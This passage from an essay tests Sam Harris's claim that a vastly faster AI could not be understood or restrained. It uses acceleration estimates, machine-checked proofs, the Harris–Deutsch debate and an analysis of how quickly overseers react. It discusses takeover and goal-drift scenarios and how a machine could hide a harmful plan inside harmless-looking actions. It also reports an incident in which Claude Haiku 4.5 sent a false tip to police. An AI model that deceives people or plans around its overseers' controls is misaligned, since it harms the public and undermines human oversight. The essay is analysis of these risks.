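Under Greenblatt's rule, Harris's millionfold speed-up in thinking would make progress about 2,000 times faster, which is 38 years of progress in a week. The rule sets no ceiling on progress because it assumes that more thinking can always partly make up for scarce chips, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that it never can. Nobody has data from anywhere near a millionfold speed-up, so 38 years is only an illustration, but even this generous figure is about 500 times smaller than Harris's 20,000 years.

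The closest thing to a direct measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

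Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Amdahl's law would give a doubling if half the work had become instantaneous, but that doesn't make it a limit. People still did a lot of the research, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The result does show that progress can lag far behind the speed of the machines, which by then were writing dozens of times faster than a typist.

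### Research that needs little but thinking

If laboratories and deliveries were the only obstacle, research that can be done on a computer should have sped up most. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that this is only partly true. Discoveries of software security flaws had soared. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June, about eight times the 2025 rate. For the encryption software OpenSSL, the rate rose about elevenfold. Mathematics had sped up somewhat by August, when METR was writing.

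Improvements to algorithms showed no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, although anyone can test a change to it by having it play thousands of games. METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle". Perhaps people spent much more money looking for security flaws, or the problems suit language models less well, or companies kept their best algorithms secret. In any case, cheap and quick experiments were not enough to produce a visible speed-up.

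Formal mathematics comes closest to the conditions that Harris's premise needs. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step, so the only experiment is running the checker. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* reports that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a five-year project in 2024 that aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. He had planned to spend 166 times as long on that reduction as the agents spent on the whole proof.

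The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof of about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had formalised it in 24 days. Georges Gonthier and his colleagues took six years, finishing in 2012, to formalise one early part of it, the odd order theorem, whose original proof runs to 255 pages. Page for page, the agents were more than 5,000 times faster, partly because Gonthier's team first had to formalise a lot of basic algebra.

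These ratios measure the agents' combined output more than the speed of any one agent, because the agents worked in parallel. If there were fifty agents, for example, the Fermat ratio would be about three per agent, though that compares each agent with Buzzard's whole project. The agents also started from proofs that people had already found, so they could divide up the work in ways that a team looking for an unknown proof often can't.

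## Whether people could understand or restrain so fast a mind

Harris's fourth premise is that people could neither understand nor constrain such a mind. He comes closest to arguing for it in his conversation with David Deutsch, six months before the TED talk.

Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, holds that brains are computers and that all computers can run the same programs, given enough time and memory. He concludes that an AI that could create new knowledge would be a person. It might know more than we do, think faster or remember more, but we could in principle understand any idea it had.

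### The exchange with Deutsch

Harris replied with the example of the teenagers who scheme for 20,000 years in a week. Their goals could move far from their parents' in that time. According to the Waking Up transcript, he said there would still be a takeoff "just by virtue of this difference in clock speed".

Deutsch answered that the AIs wouldn't get to 20,000 years all at once. They would have done 10,000 years before that, 5,000 before that, and at some point only one year, when they "would like to take us along with them". He was assuming that they would grow up in our culture and start out with our values. While they were only five years ahead, people could adopt any of their ideas that were better than ours and argue them out of any that were worse.

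Harris objected that the whole process could happen in minutes or hours. Deutsch replied that technology to make it happen over years would exist before anyone could make it happen in minutes, and that people could use this "brain add-on technology" too.

Harris suggested that add-ons linking people to an AI might be harder to build than the AI itself. He said people might even need a superintelligent AI to tell them how to link up with it, and that by then it could be "an angry little god in a box". He made the same point about implants in the TED talk, and added that companies and governments in a race will probably do whatever is easier first.

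Deutsch found this order of events a bit implausible but accepted it for the sake of argument. The AI's values would then differ from ours about as much as our descendants' values would in 20,000 years if nobody invented AI in the meantime. We might think those values horrible and be mistaken, just as people from 20,000 years ago might be mistaken about ours.

Harris thought being replaced by the AI would be worse than being replaced by distant descendants, because we would be alive when it happened. The AI might kill us to use the atoms in our bodies for something else. It might also not be conscious, in which case nobody would be enjoying whatever replaced us.

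Finally, Harris asked whether any deep principle rules such a disaster out. Deutsch said no. He said a good outcome is available "if we play our cards right", but it's also plausible that we won't. Harris pointed out that this is a much weaker claim than the one about computers, and Deutsch agreed. Both ended up accepting that a disaster was possible, but they still disagreed about whether people would have time to respond.

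### Gradual or sudden speed

That depends on whether the speed increases gradually. At a million times human speed, the teenagers finish their first year of thought in 32 seconds and their fifth in under three minutes. If somebody switches on such a machine without first building slower ones, the period in which Deutsch wants to talk to them will be over almost immediately.

An AI working at 50 times human speed would do about a year of human-level work in a week, and people can take in a year of someone's work in that time. In a week, an examiner might read a doctoral thesis that took three years to produce, so one full-time examiner could just keep up with a machine about 150 times as fast as a person. Harris's machine would need more than 6,000 examiners, and each would know only a tiny part of what it was doing.

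So far, AI speed has increased in steps, which fits Deutsch's view better than Harris's, since even the fastest large models of 2026 are only a few hundred times as fast as a typist. But the steps can be abrupt, as when OpenAI moved GPT‑5.6 Sol to Cerebras' chips.

This weakens an argument Deutsch has made since. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch calls runaway AI one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario. He says an AI that wanted better hardware would have to do experiments, which take time "no matter how fast it thinks". That is a good reason to doubt that an AI could speed itself up a millionfold overnight. But it doesn't cover the case where people spend years developing a very fast chip and then put a very capable model on it, because that model would run at full speed from the day they turned it on.

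The gap between people and a fast AI would grow large even if the AI arrived gradually. A machine thinking at 50 times human speed gains almost a year on us every week, so after one calendar year it is 49 years ahead, unless people have kept up. Deutsch's argument therefore depends on his other claim, that people can speed up too. He repeated it in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he said, we can use the same technology to think just as fast. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily.

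Harris has been right so far that fast AI would come before implants that speed up human thought. By late 2026, companies were selling access to fast models, and nobody was selling such an implant. Deutsch may be right about what is possible in the long run, but that won't help if the implants come decades after the AI. People can already have one AI explain or check the work of another, but this lets them share less of the AI's speed than an implant would, and they have to trust the AI that does the explaining or checking.

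Deutsch has not changed his mind about the danger. In a 2026 interview, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, the host introduces him as believing that AGIs (AIs with the full range of human abilities) will pose no greater risk than humans do.

### Where different goals would come from

A chess program that runs a million times faster still only plays chess. Speed doesn't give a machine goals that differ from ours, so Harris needs a separate reason to think its goals would differ.

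In the talk, Harris compares us with ants. We don't hate ants, and sometimes we step over them, but when we want to put up a building where they live, we "annihilate them without a qualm". He fears that machines far more competent than we are could treat us the same way after even a slight divergence in goals. The comparison shows why a small divergence would matter. To explain why one would occur, Harris relies on the difficulty of getting the goals exactly right when people build the machine, and he thinks we may have only one chance. This may well be true, but it would apply equally to a slow machine with the same abilities, except that people would have longer to notice the mistake.

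On the podcast Harris had also suggested that the machine's goals could drift while it thinks, which does depend on its speed. Deutsch replied that only a difference in hardware could make the AIs diverge. This is hard to reconcile with his other views. He expects 20,000 years of human culture, on ordinary human brains, to produce values that would seem alien to us. He also told the psychologist Steven Pinker, in their dialogue for Walker, that a creative system has to be able to change its values and can't also be obedient. If that's right, a creative mind's values could change enormously in a week at Harris's speed. Deutsch worries less about this than Harris does because he thinks moralities grow through error correction.

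Pinker disagreed with Deutsch about creativity. He argued that a system's goals are separate from its intelligence, so a machine could look for a new melody or a new cure without wanting freedom. On that view, more time to think gives a machine no reason to drift, but it would not fix a goal that people got wrong at the start. Deutsch's view supports Harris's worry about drift more than Pinker's does, even though Deutsch rejects that worry.

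Deutsch thinks the most plausible disaster is a slave revolt by AGIs that people have tried to restrain. He would instead make them members of society, and he points out that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to it. But parents have about twenty years to raise a child, while an AGI running at a million times human speed would go through the equivalent of those years in ten and a half minutes.

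### Checking a result without understanding it

Harris says "understand, much less constrain", which implies that people can't control what they don't understand. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a useful test of this idea, because people could rely on it long before they understood it.

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Checking a major proof usually takes months (Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026), but one independent program checked this whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the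 Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The certifiers had to understand what the proof was supposed to prove, but not how it worked. The library already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement, and several others, written independently, checked the steps. They worked from an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. Nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude, and people would want the same when dealing with Harris's machine.

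Understanding the proof took longer. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it would fill about 60,000 pages if written out in ordinary mathematics. Reading that at ten pages a day would take about 16 years. (Alpöge had first said 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke.) *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the release, it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove.

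But a long proof is not necessarily a deep one. A version of the formal proof with only 76,000 lines appeared on November 25, so most of the original 17 million were unnecessary. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had also managed to understand an earlier AI proof of a weaker result about the same problem. People can understand at least some of what these machines find, but more slowly than the machines find it.

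Many mathematicians think this delay matters greatly. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration, which Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The Chinese news report Liu (2026), in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, summarises it at length. The medallists say that solving problems is only a tool for reaching understanding, and a rough measure of it. New ideas normally go through talks, discussion and years of simplification before students can learn them, and the medallists warn that a flood of true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which such ideas develop.

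The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and hold that nothing counts as a proof unless it gives people insight. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but notes that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. He says many mathematicians may have to work together to interpret what an AI produces, and that this need not be a flaw.

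Harris asks how we could understand, "much less constrain," so fast a mind, which implies that constraining it is harder than understanding it. That is wrong for theorems, because people only need to know that a theorem is true to use it safely. Disagreement over whether they should also understand the proof is about what mathematics is for.

Most of a research team's work can't be checked this way, though. Nobody can define a safe drug or honest advice about a war in a form that a computer can check. People could refuse to act on anything the machine produces without a proof they can check. That would protect them from a lot of bad advice, but they would give up most of what they built the machine for.

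### How quickly people notice

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The model was running at ordinary speed, so the delay happened because people weren't looking or were slow to report what they had found, not because the model was too fast for them.

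The amount of thinking a machine can do before anyone reacts is its speed multiplied by the delay. With a delay of two months, Harris's machine would have had almost 170,000 years of thought. To limit it to two months of thought, people would have to react in about five seconds. A program could cut the machine off in a thousandth of a second, after 17 minutes' worth of thought, but it would first have to detect that something was wrong, and a false tip looks much like a real one.

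Thinking does no harm until it leads to action, and people can limit a machine's actions without keeping up with its thoughts. Anthropic, for example, suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding several incidents. The owners of Harris's machine might let it take only ten actions a day in the outside world and review each one first. But the machine could put the equivalent of more than 270 years of human-level work into planning each action, and one that looks harmless might be a step in a plan that nobody can see. People therefore need some understanding of what the machine is planning for limits like these to work.

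The owners could also slow it down. Harris says "you set it running for a week", but they could run it for five seconds, then switch it off and spend two months reading what it wrote. That would restore the conversation Deutsch wanted, provided the machine couldn't do anything irreversible in those five seconds. Harris expects the race to keep anyone from being so patient, since a six-month lead would, he says, be worth 500,000 years.

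### The six-month lead

Harris calls 500,000 years of thinking the minimum for a six-month lead, but that is true only if the leader's machine runs at least a million times faster than a human from the first day. If it instead starts at human speed and doubles about every nine days, it reaches a million times human speed after six months. By then it has done about 36,000 years of thinking, half of it in the last nine days. If it runs at 50 times human speed throughout, the lead amounts to 25 years of thinking.

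He also assumes that the rivals gain nothing in the meantime. They would probably have slower machines of their own, and they could learn from whatever the leader sold or published. They could quickly download a published result even if it had taken 1,000 years of thought to produce. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on November 20. OpenAI's lead on that problem had lasted about two months. A leader that kept everything secret would keep its lead for longer, but rivals could still make the same discoveries themselves.

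The last assumption is that progress grows in proportion to thought. If a tenth of the work is something other than thinking, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to tenfold, so a six-month lead would yield at most five years of progress. Five years could still decide a war. In the summer of 1940 nobody had built a nuclear reactor, and five years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs.
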